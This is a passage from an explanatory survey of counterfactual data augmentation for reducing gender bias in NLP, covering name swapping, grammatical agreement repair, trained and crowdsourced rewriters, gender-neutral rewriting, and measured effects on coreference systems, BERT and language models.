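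These reductions are smaller than they sound. If the clustering errors are spread evenly over both genders, a purity of 0.420 means about 86% of the words are still in the expected cluster, and 0.609 means about 92%. In the classifier test, CDS with names swapped did best of all the treatments, yet the classifier still recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that some such associations should remain. "Engineer" and "car" may both be stereotypically male, but engineers design cars, so an embedding should put the two words fairly close together. The tests can't separate such links from those that exist only because of gender.

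Text swapping had a clearer advantage in preserving legitimate gender information. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested 506 analogies about family words, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", which embeddings should still complete correctly after debiasing. The untreated embeddings had error rates of 9.3% on Gigaword and 8.7% on Wikipedia. The best projection variant raised these to 27.1% and 18.8%, while every swapping method lowered them slightly. Projection debiasing apparently removes some of the gender information that distinguishes words like "niece" and "nephew".

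None of the treatments did much harm to the embeddings' general quality. With CDS and names swapped, the correlation between vector similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.385 to 0.380 on Gigaword and from 0.368 to 0.362 on Wikipedia. The differences were also small when the embeddings were used to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

### Invented people

The names intervention produces coherent sentences, but they can be false. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) swapped 29 pairs of common American names in news text. Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, became "Cynthia Geithner", who doesn't exist. Their list also pairs Elizabeth with Thomas, which would turn England's Queen Elizabeth into a nonexistent King Thomas.

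False facts created by swapping names hardly matter for a word embedding, which doesn't store who held which office. A language model does learn such facts, and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) would show it Timothy Geithner and an invented Cynthia Geithner equally often. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) still lists factual correctness among the unsolved problems of CDA. A program could look up full names in an encyclopedia and leave those of famous people unchanged, but then text about famous executives, most of whom are men, would keep the stereotype.

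Hossain and colleagues reduced bias in BERT by training it further on sentences with swapped names. They measured how much more probability the model assigned to names of one gender than the other in sentences about 60 occupations. The typical ratio fell from about 2.6 to about 1.4 in the smaller version of BERT, and from about 3.5 to nearly 1 (equal probability) in the larger version.

However, they tested the same names and occupations they used to choose and swap the training sentences, so the scores don't show whether the effect extends to other names. They also couldn't run the names test on RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, because many of the names aren't single tokens in those models' vocabularies. *GKnow* matches token counts for names, as it does for other gendered words.

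### Age, ethnicity and country

A first name also suggests when and where someone was born. Hossain and colleagues pair Daniel with Betty and Kenneth with Ashley, but to American readers Betty sounds much older than Daniel, and Ashley much younger than Kenneth. The matching by Hall Maudslay and colleagues has the same weakness, because it adds up each name's counts from every birth year since 1880, regardless of when the name was popular.

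Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave small open models sentences like "\_ is going to a 20th high school reunion" and asked which of two American names fitted better. The order of the names had the largest effect on the answer, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. A test that replaces Daniel with Betty may therefore partly measure the effect of age.

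Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race can change a model's answer. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the audit of emergency triage, such swaps, for example Keisha to Aaliyah, changed DeepSeek-V3.1's urgency rating in 9.9% of 9,346 cases. Changing the stated gender but keeping the name changed the rating in 11.0% of cases, and changing both changed it in 12.0%. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, which the study didn't measure for this model.

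The direction of the changes is more informative. The model was about equally likely to rate the female or the male patient as less urgent when only the name changed. It rated the female version as less urgent 1.57 times as often as the male version when only the gender changed, and 2.15 times as often when both changed. A researcher who counted only how many answers changed could mistake much of the effect of a new name for gender bias. Comparing the results with same-gender name changes, as this study did, guards against that.

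The names intervention doesn't account for ethnicity, so it may pair a name common among Black Americans with one common among white Americans. This confounds a test, but its effect on training is less clear, since mixing the two names' contexts might also weaken racial stereotypes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested deliberately swapping names to reduce racial bias, but expected suitable pairs to be hard to find.

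The list is also specific to the United States. Jean is mainly a woman's name there and a man's name in France. In an English article about a Frenchman called Jean, the program would replace "Jean" with a different male name and "he" with "she". The list leaves out nicknames that don't appear in official records.

Recent tests use more carefully chosen names. *EQUITRIAGE* draws each replacement from names that match the patient's race. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) requires names that recruiters in the US or UK would associate with a particular group, that clearly indicate gender, and that were common among people born between 1970 and 2000. Surnames must also match the group. The names intervention could similarly add typical birth year and ethnicity to its two coordinates, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each.

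Keeping the name and changing only the pronoun avoids most of these problems. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, does this with 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". The study can therefore include people who go by "they", which a list of male and female names can't. In training text, a program could leave a name like Taylor alone and swap the gendered words around it, but most people in the news don't have gender-neutral names.

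Some current methods don't handle names. Demir and colleagues leave names unchanged, so "Tom said he was tired" becomes "Tom said she was tired". They acknowledge that a language model could change the names and track who each pronoun refers to, but they were concerned about the cost and about demographic changes that the rewriting model might itself introduce.

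## Rewriting sentences instead of single words

A program that swaps one word at a time leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. This mostly works in English, where articles and adjectives don't change with gender. In Spanish, Hebrew and Maltese they do, so swapping a noun usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. Some researchers have added a step that repairs the grammar. For English, where wrong meanings are the bigger problem, others have trained models to rewrite whole sentences. Nearly all of these methods still need a word list.

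### Making the rest of a Spanish sentence agree

The Spanish for "The German engineer is very skilled" shows how much can depend on one noun.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | the | engineer | German | is | very | skilled |
| Original | El | ingeniero | alemán | es | muy | experto |
| Only the noun swapped | El | ingeniera | alemán | es | muy | experto |
| Correct | La | ingeniera | alemana | es | muy | experta |

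To swap a noun's gender in Spanish, the program needs to know which other words depend on that noun. Adding *el*/*la* to the pair list wouldn't be enough, because the program would swap every article. In *El ingeniero vendió el coche* ("The engineer sold the car"), the first *el* has to become *la* when *ingeniero* becomes *ingeniera*, but the second has to stay because it goes with *coche*.

Zmigrod and colleagues find this out in four steps:

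1. Parse the sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, and tag every word with its part of speech, gender and number.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags must change to match.
4. Generate the new word forms from the tags. For example, *experto* tagged as feminine plural becomes *expertas*.

The third step uses a Markov random field, a probability model that multiplies many small scores to rate a whole set of tags at once:

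$$\Pr(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\, \psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

Here *m* is the set of tags, *T* the tree and *p* the parts of speech. Each link in the tree joins word *i* to word *j* and has a label *ℓ*, such as "adjective modifying a noun". The score *ψ* is high when the tags of two linked words agree as the grammar requires. The score *φ* discourages unnecessary changes. It equals *α* > 1 if a word keeps its old tag, and 1 if the tag changes.

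Suppose *ψ* is 10 when an article agrees with its noun and 1 when it doesn't (both numbers are invented). Zmigrod and colleagues set the logarithm of *α* to 1, which makes *α* about 2.7. Once the noun is feminine, keeping *el* scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, while changing it to *la* scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the article changes.

The model learns *ψ* from ordinary sentences that linguists have annotated, 14,187 in Spanish and 5,241 in Hebrew. It therefore needs no examples of swapped sentences, which didn't exist when the group started.

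To test the method, native speakers changed the gender of a noun in 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. The table compares the learned model with a few hand-written agreement rules. Precision is the percentage of the program's gender changes that were right, recall is the percentage of the necessary changes it made, and F1 combines the two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
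| Spanish, hand-written rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, learned model | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| Hebrew, hand-written rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, learned model | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 86.8 |

The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look because, judging by the published scores, only about a fifth of the words needed a new gender. A program that changed nothing would get roughly 80% of the tags right. Recall is more informative. The learned model missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew, where verbs carry gender too. The test sentences averaged 37 words, so many probably still contained at least one gender mismatch.

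Some misses occur because the model doesn't represent whether two nouns describe the same person. In *Él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("He is an engineer and a writer"), changing *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* may leave *escritor* masculine. Two nouns joined by "and" don't normally have to share a gender, so *ψ* adds little weight to changing the second one, and *φ* favours leaving it unchanged.

The method still needs a list of nouns that refer to people. Zmigrod and colleagues extracted one from WordNet and corrected it by hand, which gave 259 pairs in Spanish and 95 in Hebrew. Words with several senses cause problems, as they do in English. *Alemán* can mean a German man or the German language, so the program could turn *habla alemán* ("he speaks German") into the ungrammatical *habla alemana*.

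Repairing the agreement makes a large difference to a model trained on the text. The group trained language models on Wikipedia sentences in four languages and compared the probabilities of phrases such as *el ingeniero bueno* and *la ingeniera buena* ("the good engineer"). If the logarithms in the paper are natural ones, the masculine phrase was about 41 times as probable as the feminine one before any swapping, and about 7 times as probable after training with the repaired sentences. With the naive swap, it was still about 47 times as probable. (The paper prints a bigger gap for the naive swap than its own probabilities give.)

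After training on naively swapped text, the model also gave the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* nearly 100 times the probability of the correct *la ingeniera buena*. This is expected, since the swap produces many phrases like the first and few like the second.

The repaired text reduced measured stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average across many nouns and four adjectives, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It preserved grammar better than the naive swap in every language tested except Hebrew.

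### Translating the sentences, or only the list

Swapping is even harder when training a translation system, because each English sentence is paired with a translation that has to change in the same way. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) swapped the gendered words in the English sentences, which is easy, and used a translation system to produce new German, Spanish or Hebrew versions and handle the grammatical agreement.

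They fine-tuned (trained a little further) their finished systems on the result. They then tested the systems on sentences like "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", where the translation should make the doctor a woman. The table shows the percentage of people in these sentences whose gender the systems translated correctly.

| Extra training text | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
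| None | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Gendered sentences, not swapped | 60.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| The same sentences plus swapped copies | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| 388 simple sentences about jobs | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |

The swapped copies helped in German, made no real difference in Spanish and made results worse in Hebrew. A likely reason is that Saunders and Byrne translated the swapped sentences with the same biased system they were trying to fix. Their Spanish system translated people as male more than six times as often as female. It could easily translate "the engineer finished her work" as if the engineer were a man, and the new training text would then repeat the error.

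The 388 sentences in the last row follow one pattern, with two sentences for each of 194 jobs, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". Saunders and Byrne machine-translated them and checked the results by hand. Training on them took minutes. Many of the jobs also appear in the test, but a version without those jobs still scored 71.2, 64.1 and 56.5. A small set of correct sentences clearly worked better than a large set of doubtful ones, at least on this test, which is entirely about jobs.

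However, general translation quality fell by one or two points on BLEU, a 100-point score for similarity to human translations. To avoid this, Saunders and Byrne kept the original system's translation, listed the other gendered forms of each word in it, and let the retrained system choose among them. This gave 74.5% in German, 64.2% in Spanish and 58.4% in Hebrew with no loss of quality. The method is in effect a swap in which a model picks the combination of word forms, so no one has to write agreement rules.

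Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, took the opposite approach for Maltese and translated only the word list. Maltese has a Semitic core and strong Romance influences, and gender affects its verbs as well as its nouns. They machine-translated the 222-pair list and had a Maltese-speaking linguist correct it. Some pairs disappeared because two English words had the same translation (*tfajla* covers both "gal" and "chick"). Others disappeared because they contained words with no Maltese equivalent, such as "brideprice" and "toque". That left 193 pairs.

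A script then searched about 411,000 sentences and swapped only the listed words. It altered 17.4% of the sentences, close to the 18.3% that the original list altered in English text. In a sample of 200 altered sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors. If the sample is typical, about 18,000 faulty sentences went into the training text, too many to correct by hand.

Galea and Borg trained two Maltese versions of BERT further on the original and swapped text. They measured the effect partly with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including gender. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which a model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 50 is ideal. The score of the model trained only on Maltese improved from 55.4 to 49.2. The multilingual model's score went from 51.2 to 48.8, which is no closer to 50, although Galea and Borg count any decrease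 as an improvement.

On a second measure, a version of WEAT for whole sentences, the average effect size fell from 0.53 to 0.46 for the first model and from 0.54 to 0.46 for the second. But the multilingual model did better, at 0.35, when Galea and Borg trained it on the same sentences without swapping and only adjusted dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The swap may therefore not be the reason that model improved.

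These scores also don't measure how the faulty sentences affected the models' Maltese. The Spanish results suggest that a model can learn incorrect agreement from such sentences, and its bias score could improve at the same time.

### Training a model on corrected swaps

In English, a dictionary swap mainly fails by missing words that aren't in its list and by swapping words in the wrong sense. A model trained on enough good examples might avoid both faults, but it needs pairs of original and swapped sentences to learn from. The obvious way to produce those pairs is a dictionary swap, so they would contain the same mistakes.

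Tokpo and Calders therefore cleaned up the output of a dictionary swap before training on it. They began with the word list and name pairs used by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, which had produced "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Their program then works as follows:

1. Swap the words and names using the dictionary.
2. Find words that look out of place, using ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, and blank them out. "The men are duchesses" becomes "The men are" followed by a gap.
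3. Fill the gaps with BART, a model trained to restore damaged text.
4. Discard sentences that, according to a classifier, still have their original gender.
5. Train another copy of BART to turn the original sentences into the corrected ones.

During the last step, a second model tries to predict gender from the output of the first. The training minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log P(\bar{g} \mid z)$$

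The first term is large when the rewriter, given the original sentence *x*, assigns a low probability to the words *y* of the corrected sentence. In the second term, *z* summarises the rewriter's output and *ḡ* is the opposite of the original gender, so the term is large when the output still seems to have the original gender. The second term therefore penalises the rewriter for leaving in a "himself" that the dictionary missed.

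Tokpo and Calders tested sentence rewriting on online biographies and on comments from a discussion site. Lower perplexity means more fluent text. "Gender changed" is based on a classifier's estimate of how much of the text has switched gender.

| | Biographies: perplexity | Biographies: gender changed | Comments: perplexity | Comments: gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 56.6 | 0.0% | 100.8 | 21.3% |
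| Dictionary swap with names | 59.8 | 98.7% | 109.5 | 75.7% |
| Trained rewriter | 59.7 | 99.0% | 92.8 | 76.3% |

The gains are negligible for the biographies. The rewriter makes the comments more fluent, but they end up more fluent than the originals. This suggests that it also tidies up spelling and grammar, which it isn't meant to do. The comments' gender scores are also unreliable, because the classifier was trained on biographies and gave even the unaltered comments a score of 21.3%.

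The published examples are more persuasive than the scores. The rewriter changed "Mark" to "Helen" where the dictionary had left the name unchanged, and it turned "prides himself" into "prides herself". It also restored most of the academic degrees.

But it can change things that have nothing to do with gender, a mistake a dictionary can't make. One woman's "Bachelor of Nursing" became a man's "Master of Nursing". "I couldn't read an article" became "I didn't even read an article", and a cookbook called "Eat This Again" became "Eat That Again". These errors are harder to catch than "Spinster of Nursing" because the sentences read well. A fluency score can't detect them, and the study had no outside readers check the output.

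Correcting the training sentences seems to help, but it is unclear how much. When Tokpo and Calders trained the rewriter on uncorrected swaps, the gender score for biographies fell from 99.0% to 66.4%. In a follow-up study, a similar rewriter trained on uncorrected swaps scored 98.7% and was only somewhat less fluent, so the large drop in the first study may have had another cause.

The follow-up, *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024), also tried to do without a handmade list. The user supplies one pair, such as she/he. A classifier learns to tell the two words' embeddings apart and is then used to find other words that fall clearly on one side. A second model separates the gender part of each word's embedding from the rest, replaces that part with the average for the other gender, and looks up the resulting word.

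The list it produced has sensible pairs such as actress/actor and aunt/uncle, but also beautiful/handsome and Jesus/Mary. Swapping beautiful/handsome turns "she is beautiful" into "he is handsome", so "beautiful" stays tied to women. Schmidt's automatic search in 2015 also produced unsuitable pairs, such as surgeon/nurse.

The rewriter trained with this list was more fluent than the dictionary swap on all three collections tested. It was about as good at changing gender in biographies (98.5% against 98.6%) but worse in online comments (70.7% against 79.0%). The automatic list therefore saves work with some loss in performance, and reading through it for stereotypes would take only a few minutes.

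### Learning from rewrites by people

Instead of correcting a program's mistakes, researchers can pay people to write the examples. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) hired 524 crowdworkers over five months to build PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 passages with rewritten versions. About 70% of the rewrites change someone's gender, and the rest change race, ethnicity or age.

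The passages came from books, Wikipedia, film reviews and collections of questions. The researchers found suitable ones by ranking passages with a name finder and a list of 785 words and names associated with particular groups. The workers then followed three stages, starting by marking words that reveal a person's gender, race or age and ending by rewriting the passage for a different group. They had to change every word that referred to that person.

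Zhao and colleagues asked crowdworkers to change the gender of people in written passages, but reduced the answers to word-for-word rules. Qian and colleagues later also used crowdworkers, but kept each rewritten passage whole and trained BART on the pairs of original and rewritten passages. The resulting model takes as input a passage, one word in it and a target such as "man", "woman" or "non-binary".

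Unlike a swap, this approach changes the gender of only one person. In a passage about Queen Victoria, the rewriter produced "King Victor" and changed "she" to "he" throughout, but left Albert as a future husband. A dictionary swap would also have changed "husband" to "wife". A one-person rewrite can therefore create text about same-sex couples even when the original has none, which ordinary swapping never does. It can also change "he" to "they" for one person and leave everyone else unchanged, so it isn't limited to the masculine and feminine columns of a word-pair list.

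The rewriter came closer to what people write than two rule-based programs did. Turning its output into the human version took 5.2 word changes on average, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the rule-based programs. It rewrote "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" as "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek". One rule-based program wrote "kiss him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing.

Its mistakes come from several places:

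- **The workers.** Some made typos, and some used terms that many people avoid, such as "Blacks" as a noun. Names were a matter of opinion. Asked to make "Malcolm" Black, some workers kept the name and others replaced it.
- **The rewriter.** It wrote "A Asian" where a person had written "An Asian". When it made an eleven-year-old narrator twenty, it also turned "boys my age" into "men my age", which at least fits the new age.
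- **The task.** King Victor never existed, so the method has the same problem with false facts as swapping names. Workers also left words for body parts unchanged. Qian and colleagues kept these passages on purpose, to include transgender people.

Four experts checked 300 of the passages and judged their quality fairly high. The workers agreed on about 95% of words, but most words in a rewrite stay the same, so that figure would be high even if they often disagreed about the words that change.

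PANDA uses example rewrites instead of word pairs, but Qian and colleagues still use a word list when they rewrite a large collection. The rewriter can only change words selected from that list, so a passage stays the same if its only gendered word is missing from it.

To test the rewriting, they applied it to RoBERTa's training text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, from scratch. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the amount of text didn't change. With the smaller of two collections (16 gigabytes), the share of WEAT-style tests showing significant bias fell from 53.5% for RoBERTa to 40.0% for FairBERTa. The CrowS-Pairs score for gender barely changed, from 52.3 to 51.9. Both models averaged 83.3 on six language-understanding tasks.

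With the larger collection (160 gigabytes), the share of significant tests fell further, from 60.0% to 36.7%, but the CrowS-Pairs score for race got worse. The rewriting changed gender, race and age together, so none of these results isolates the effect of changing gender. The results do show that a model can learn ordinary English from text that another model has partly rewritten.

### Letting a language model choose from a list

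Today's language models can rewrite a sentence without special training. In the FairFlow study, ChatGPT changed "Miss Earth" to "Mr. Earth" and "most beautiful girls" to "most handsome guys", both of which suit the context. But it tended to skip names, especially those of public figures, so names and pronouns sometimes didn't match. Rewriting every sentence this way is also expensive, and the model may introduce its own biases.

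In December 2025, Görge and colleagues published a compromise that limits a language model to small decisions. The program uses a word list to find gendered words and candidate replacements. It skips any sentence that contains a year or certain political or historical keywords, which should protect facts such as the date when women won the vote. In the remaining sentences, a language model picks the candidate that fits best, and a second prompt checks the result for grammar and factual errors. In 20% of cases, the program instead picks a candidate at random to keep the wording varied.

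GPT-4.1, a language model, also helped make the list by suggesting more than a thousand words for each gender. The researchers kept the pairs whose words were most common in their text. A person then checked these 324 pairs and rejected more than half, including manager/manageress. The same person checked the 222-pair list and kept 171 pairs.

One of the researchers judged 100 sentences from the new method and 100 from an ordinary dictionary swap. The new method was right in 77% of cases and the dictionary swap in 40%. Leaving a sentence alone counts as right if it shouldn't change, so part of the improvement comes from changing fewer sentences. The new method altered about 80,000, and the dictionary swap about 190,000.

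The new method also balanced the text better than the dictionary did, despite making fewer changes. About 72% of the gendered words in the original collection were male. The researchers' imbalance score, which for two genders is the distance from an even split, fell from 0.216 to 0.080 with the new method and to 0.121 with the dictionary. The dictionary version may have overshot, because it swaps words only from the more common gender to the less common one, with a probability of one half, which would reduce the male share from 72% to 36%.

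If the right word isn't on the candidate list, the language model has to use a worse one or the check has to reject the sentence. The filters also exclude sentences with years from rewriting. These are common in biographies and history, so text about famous men keeps much of its old imbalance. The check could also reject sentences merely because they are unusual, including those that put women in typically male jobs, which the method is meant to produce.

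### Removing gender instead of swapping it

All these methods try to give men and women the same contexts. Another option is to remove gender from the text, so that "he is a fireman" becomes "they are a firefighter". This requires a list that pairs each gendered word with a neutral variant rather than a counterpart of the other gender. Bartl and Leavy, who also wrote the program that infers gender from dictionary definitions, compiled such a list with 692 gender-exclusive terms.

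A neutral list avoids many of the problems with pairs. "Manager" needs no partner, "chairman" and "chairwoman" can both become "chairperson", and nobody has to decide whether a nun corresponds to a monk or a priest. Singular "they" also includes people who are neither men nor women. But the text loses information. A story about a brother and a sister is hard to follow if both are called "sibling" and "they".

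The two approaches also teach a model different things. After CDA, "engineer" appears equally often with "he" and "she", while in neutral text it appears only with "they". Neutral text would give a model trained from scratch no basis for linking engineers with men, but it would also contain nothing to counter that link in a model that had already learned it.

Rewriting text to be neutral rarely removes all the gendered language, either. Görge and colleagues examined a version of their collection that used neutral terms in place of gender-exclusive ones and "they" in place of the pronouns. This version had fewer gendered words, but about 65% of those left were male, compared with 72% before.

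Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the neutral text. Earlier studies, including Bartl and Leavy's, had compared a fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning. Görge and colleagues also compared it with a model fine-tuned on unaltered text. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 64.1 on CrowS-Pairs both before and after training on neutral text, but 60.3 after training on unaltered text. On a test with questions that don't give enough information to answer, neutral text increased gender bias in two of the models, while unaltered text reduced it in all three.

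Neutral text did better when the models completed sentences about jobs, such as "The nurse is a". The table gives the female share of the gendered words that Llama 3.1 8B produced, calculated from the published imbalance scores. An even split would be 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 21% |
| Unaltered text | 60% | 20% |
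| Neutral text | 55% | 23% |
| Dictionary swap | 85% | 64% |
| Swap with words chosen by a language model | 74% | 47% |

Neutral text brought the female jobs close to an even split, though unaltered text produced most of the same shift. Neutral text hardly affected the male jobs. Swapped text, by contrast, shifted the male jobs a lot but made the female jobs even more female. This fits the way these swaps work, since they only turn men into women. Swapping in both directions might avoid the problem, but the experiment didn't test that.

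Neutral rewriting is also much easier in English than in the languages this section began with. A program for Spanish would have to find a neutral form for the article, the noun and both adjectives in *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto*. In 2020, Saunders and Byrne wrote that German, Spanish and Hebrew had no widely accepted non-binary forms, so there may be no suitable forms to put on the list for a sentence like this one.

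## What training on swapped text does to models

Nearly every team that has trained a model on swapped text has measured less gender bias afterwards, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. It is large on tests that put "he" or "she" near a job title, and it often disappears on other tasks, such as working out a person's profession from a biography. The loss of language ability also varies, from almost none to serious.

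### Coreference systems in 2018

Zhao and colleagues wrote WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, to test whether coreference systems rely on stereotypes. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. A sentence on this pattern would be "The lawyer hired the secretary because she needed help with the filing". The pronoun refers to the lawyer whether it is "she" or "he", because people hire when they need help. In the US labour statistics they used, women were 35% of lawyers and 95% of secretaries. The sentence is therefore stereotyped with "he" and anti-stereotyped with "she", and an unbiased system should do equally well on both versions.

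Sentences like this one, which require knowledge of the world, are called Type 1. In Type 2 sentences, such as "The lawyer called the secretary and thanked her for the file", grammar is enough to tell who the pronoun refers to. "Her" can't refer to the lawyer, because the sentence would then need "herself".

The researchers trained a neural coreference system on OntoNotes plus a swapped copy, with names replaced by codes and word embeddings debiased by projection. With all three changes, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of the test sentences fell from 27.2 to 2.1 F1 points on Type 1 and from 11.3 to 0.4 on Type 2.

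The Type 1 gap narrowed because the score on stereotyped sentences dropped from 74.9 to 62.4, while the score on anti-stereotyped ones rose from 47.7 to 60.3. The average stayed at 61.3. Apparently the untreated system had been getting many stereotyped sentences right only because the stereotype matched the correct answer.

The average on Type 2 sentences fell from 82.9 to 78.2, which is harder to excuse because grammar gives the answer there. But the average rose slightly on the development set, the sentences researchers use while building a system. The researchers ran each system only once on the test sentences, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The score on ordinary OntoNotes text fell from 67.2 to 66.5.

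The table shows the gaps on the development set separately for the three treatments, for both the neural system and an older system that relies on hand-designed features. "Other resources" are the debiased embeddings for the neural system and, for the older system, balanced versions of the lists it uses, which record how often a phrase appears in male and female contexts.

| Treatment | Neural: Type 1 | Neural: Type 2 | Older: Type 1 | Older: Type 2 |
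|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Codes for names | 21.3 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Codes and other resources | 7.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Codes and swapped text | 5.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

In the neural system, swapped text and debiased embeddings each removed most of the bias that remained after names were replaced with codes. In the older system, swapped text had little effect, and nearly all of the reduction came from the balanced lists. This makes sense because swapping the training text doesn't change a list that the system looks up elsewhere. The well-known drop from 27.2 to 2.1 therefore reflects more than swapping alone. In the neural system, swapping probably accounts for about 15 of those points, or somewhat fewer if the embeddings have already been debiased.

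### A language model's bias during training

Lu and colleagues tested two coreference systems and a small language model trained on WikiText-2. Their bias score, described earlier, is the average change in a model's score for an occupation when "he" is changed to "she". They measured performance by F1 score (higher is better) for the coreference systems and by perplexity (lower is better) for the language model.

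| Model | Treatment | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, fixed embeddings | None | 3.00 | 67.2 |
| | CDA, grammatical swap | 1.03 | 67.4 |
| | Projection debiasing | 2.03 | 67.1 |
| | Both | 0.51 | 67.1 |
| Coreference, trainable embeddings | None | 2.95 | 69.1 |
| | CDA, grammatical swap | 0.93 | 69.0 |
| | Projection before training | 2.50 | 68.8 |
| | Projection after training | 0.90 | 66.0 |
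| | CDA, then projection after training | 2.03 | 66.1 |
| Language model | None | 0.054 | 83.4 |
| | CDA, grammatical swap | 0.029 | 84.0 |
| | CDA, naive swap | 0.008 | 83.6 |
| | Projection after training | 0.015 | 1,128.2 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduced bias by 66% in the first coreference system and by 68% in the second, with almost no change in accuracy. In the language model, the grammatical swap reduced bias by 46% and the naive swap by 85%. The language model's scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, so its bias of 0.054 before swapping means that changing the pronoun typically altered an occupation's probability by about 5.5%. After the naive swap, changing the pronoun altered it by 0.8%.

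The naive swap probably did better because it also changes words that refer to named people, who appear often in Wikipedia. It had an advantage in the test as well, since Lu and colleagues used the same swap to make the test sentences. They attribute the naive swap's slightly lower perplexity to chance, given the small collection.

Projection debiasing ruined the language model, raising its perplexity to 1,128. The model's later layers had adapted to the original embeddings, so they no longer matched the embeddings once debiasing changed them.

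Debiasing the embeddings before training avoids that problem but has little effect if training can change them again. In the second coreference system it cut bias by only 15%, because the system relearned the stereotypes from its training text. Swapping the text removes that source of bias. CDA prevented most of the growth in bias that Lu and colleagues saw during ordinary training. With the naive swap, the language model's bias rose briefly and then settled near zero.

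Combining methods can also overcorrect. When the researchers trained the second coreference system on swapped text and then debiased its embeddings, the bias score of 2.03 came entirely from a preference for women. Debiasing the embeddings both before and after training on swapped text gave a bias of 2.89, nearly equal in size to the original but in the opposite direction.

### BERT, and an alternative without word pairs

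These 2018 systems are now obsolete. Two years later, Webster and colleagues trained the large version of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text with swapped copies added. They compared the result with a much simpler treatment, further training the public BERT model with more dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a model, which might weaken associations between words in a sentence, and it needs no list of gendered words.

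They used several measures:

- **Coreference.** How closely a model's tendency to link "she" with a job tracks the share of women in that job.
- **Sentence similarity.** Whether a model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer in meaning to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking", and how closely such differences track the share of women in the job.
- **Biographies.** Whether a classifier recognises, say, male surgeons more reliably than female ones, and how steeply this gap changes with the share of women in the profession.
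- **Completions.** How many of the words a model uses to fill a gap depend significantly on gender, as in "The poetess likes to" followed by a blank. One version uses gendered nouns and the other uses first names.

| | Untreated | More dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Completions, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
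| Completions, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on coreference | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

A score of zero in the first five rows means no link with gender. CDA nearly eliminated the link in the sentence similarity test, although the result varied a lot between runs. It barely changed accuracy. Dropout did better than CDA on coreference and much better on names, but it lowered coreference accuracy by five points. Neither treatment helped with the biographies.

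The tests on which CDA worked used the same kind of gendered words that the swap had changed. The swap hadn't changed first names, and the model's completions for them hardly improved. Webster and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, replacing only names starting with A to M and then testing the model on names starting with N to Z.

Always choosing a replacement of the other gender reduced the number of gendered completions for the untouched names from 2.5 to 2.3, while choosing one of a random gender reduced it to 2.0. Webster and colleagues took this as a sign that CDA can weaken a model's general concept of gender, beyond the words on the list. The evidence is weak because the effect is small and random replacement oddly did best, even though always choosing the other gender is what balances the counts.

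The benefits partly survived further training. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary sentence similarity data, the gender associations began to return but stayed much weaker than those in the public BERT model. So a developer could treat a model once and keep some of the benefit after fine-tuning it for particular tasks.

### Text that models write

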